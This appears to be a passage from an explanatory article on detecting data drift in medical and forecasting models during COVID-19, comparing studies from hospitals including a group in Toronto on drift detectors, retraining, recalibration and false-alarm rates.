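The model's accuracy hardly changed when COVID-19 arrived. The combined test still raised an alarm, and it detected another change as the first wave ended, but with a delay. Some delay was inevitable because a sample drawn from 30 days of X-rays contains few pandemic images at first.

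The researchers then created artificial shifts by adding more patients of one kind. With 4,000 images in each sample, the combined test detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but needed a 30% increase for patients over 65 and a 40% increase for men. With 500 images, it never detected the increase in men. This hospital group produced about 130 usable X-rays a day, so collecting 4,000 took roughly a month. A hospital producing 20 a day would need more than six months.

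Kore and colleagues conclude that monitoring a model's performance alone is a poor way to detect data drift. They acknowledge that this is partly true by definition, since performance monitoring can't detect changes that don't affect performance. A hospital manager might consider alarms about such changes a nuisance if the model's accuracy is steady.

That reply would be right in some cases, but a steady accuracy figure can mislead. The model had no category for COVID-19, so it could do well on its 14 findings without identifying the new disease. The answers it was scored against came from software that read radiologists' reports, and a change in how radiologists wrote could have distorted them. Kore and colleagues also warn about outdated samples. Suppose a model is wrong for 8% of men and 20% of women, and a hospital checks it every month on 90 men and 10 women. The check gives an error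 rate of 9.2%. If the hospital's patients are now 10% men and 90% women, the true rate is 18.8%, but the check will still give 9.2%.

People did not need the detector in this case, because radiologists could plainly see both the unusual lungs and the drop in other patients.

### Seven Toronto hospitals

A related group, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), looked for shifts that people would be less likely to see. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment* used records of 143,049 patients on general medical wards. The group's model predicted every day whether a patient would die in hospital within two weeks, and they applied the MMD test to its predictions to detect shifts.

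The test found no shift when it compared pandemic patients as a whole with earlier ones. Moving a 14-day window through the records revealed a shift in April 2020, during Ontario's first wave and lockdown. A hospital that had pooled six months of data to get a bigger sample would have missed it. Bigger samples make a test more sensitive to lasting changes, but they can also dilute a short one.

The detector also found unpublicized changes at one hospital, where the number of tests for BNP (a marker of heart failure) and D-dimer (a marker of blood clots) changed in the years before the pandemic. After these changes, the model got noticeably worse at ranking patients with lung disease. An upgrade to another blood test, troponin, produced no detectable shift, although hospital staff would have known about the upgrade and might well have worried about it instead of the changes in BNP and D-dimer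 testing.

The best argument for detectors in these studies is that they can flag changes doctors might overlook. Doctors in Toronto knew in April 2020 that something had changed, but a doctor on the wards would have had much less reason to connect a change in how often colleagues ordered D-dimer tests with a mortality model.

But slow change isn't always harmful. Kolla and colleagues found no significant drift in the veterans' model between its 2016 and 2018 scores. Most changes in its inputs came with the pandemic.

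### What to do after an alarm

Subasri and colleagues also retrained the model automatically whenever the detector raised an alarm. This worked better than retraining on a fixed schedule, and better than leaving the model alone during the pandemic. They report a gain of 0.44 on the ranking measure, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, but this figure may be a misprint. A gain that large would mean the unaltered model scored at most 0.56, yet it scored between 0.75 and 0.87 for the main groups of patients they describe.

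A simpler option for electricity forecasters is to correct a model's output without changing the model. *Impact of COVID-19 lockdown in short-term load forecasting* (López, Valero and Senabre, 2025) proposes a method for Spain that detects when a forecast is out of control and then modifies it. The paper reports that this reduces errors during the periods the method flags. The French adaptive models needed no alarm because they adjusted slightly after every forecast. An alarm-based correction leaves good forecasts alone in normal times, but it doesn't correct errors too small to trigger the alarm.

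Neither retraining nor lowering the cutoff suits a case like Penn's. Retraining on data from the summer of 2020 would have meant waiting months for outcomes, and patients were having tests again by the time the new model would have been ready. Lowering the cutoff would have been quick, but someone would have had to raise it again as scores recovered. The hospital could also have called in patients who had missed their tests, which would have helped the patients and improved the model's predictions.

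Recalibration, a standard repair, adjusts a model's percentages without changing the order of patients. Kolla and colleagues point out that it may therefore not suit the veterans' score, which is a ranking. If recalibration lowers every prediction for the highest-risk tenth from 20% to 15%, the same people are still in that tenth.

People therefore need to plan how to respond to an alarm. Bank regulators had such a plan for trading models that broke their limits too often, though they suspended the consequences in 2020. Kore and colleagues want hospitals to have guidance on what to do once a detector finds drift. *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful*, a paper on chest X-rays, examines what kind of change has happened, and what action it justifies, when detectors disagree.

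### Detectors compared with people

Detection software has done well in tests on pandemic data, but the people who produced these results already knew about the pandemic. A control limit would have detected the French lockdown within a day, a chart of flagged appointments could have exposed Penn's decline in months rather than years, and the Toronto detector found the April shift.

Subasri and colleagues' study is the clearest example of a detector designed with hindsight. They chose how often to update, how many patients to test, how much recent data to use and what p-value should trigger an alarm by trying different settings on records from March 2019 to August 2020, then judged the method on the same period. A hospital in February 2020 would have had to choose without knowing that a pandemic was coming, and might have picked the pooled comparison that found nothing. Kore and colleagues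 relied more on conventional settings, but they also knew which months to look at. The Penn chart has the same weakness, since the idea of watching that particular number comes from knowing what went wrong.

The two Canadian studies also don't report how often their detectors raise false alarms in ordinary years. At a significance threshold of 0.05, one independent test a week produces two or three false alarms a year. A hospital with 20 models would get about one a week, and someone would have to investigate each of them. Lowering the threshold to 0.01, as in Toronto, would cut the hospital's total to about ten a year, but real shifts would take longer to detect.

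Few hospitals seem ready for this work. Parikh told KFF Health News that many institutions don't routinely monitor how their algorithms perform. Healthcare Innovation's *Experts* (2025) quotes Robert Califf, then head of the US Food and Drug Administration, as saying he didn't believe a single American health system could validate an AI algorithm in clinical use.

A fairer comparison would choose a detector's settings using only data up to 2019, count its alarms in those years, and then run it unchanged on data from 2020 to see whether it raised an alarm before the first person reported a problem. Michigan probably has the data for this, because its software kept calculating sepsis scores while the alerts were off. The committee that paused the alerts may still know the date of the first complaint.
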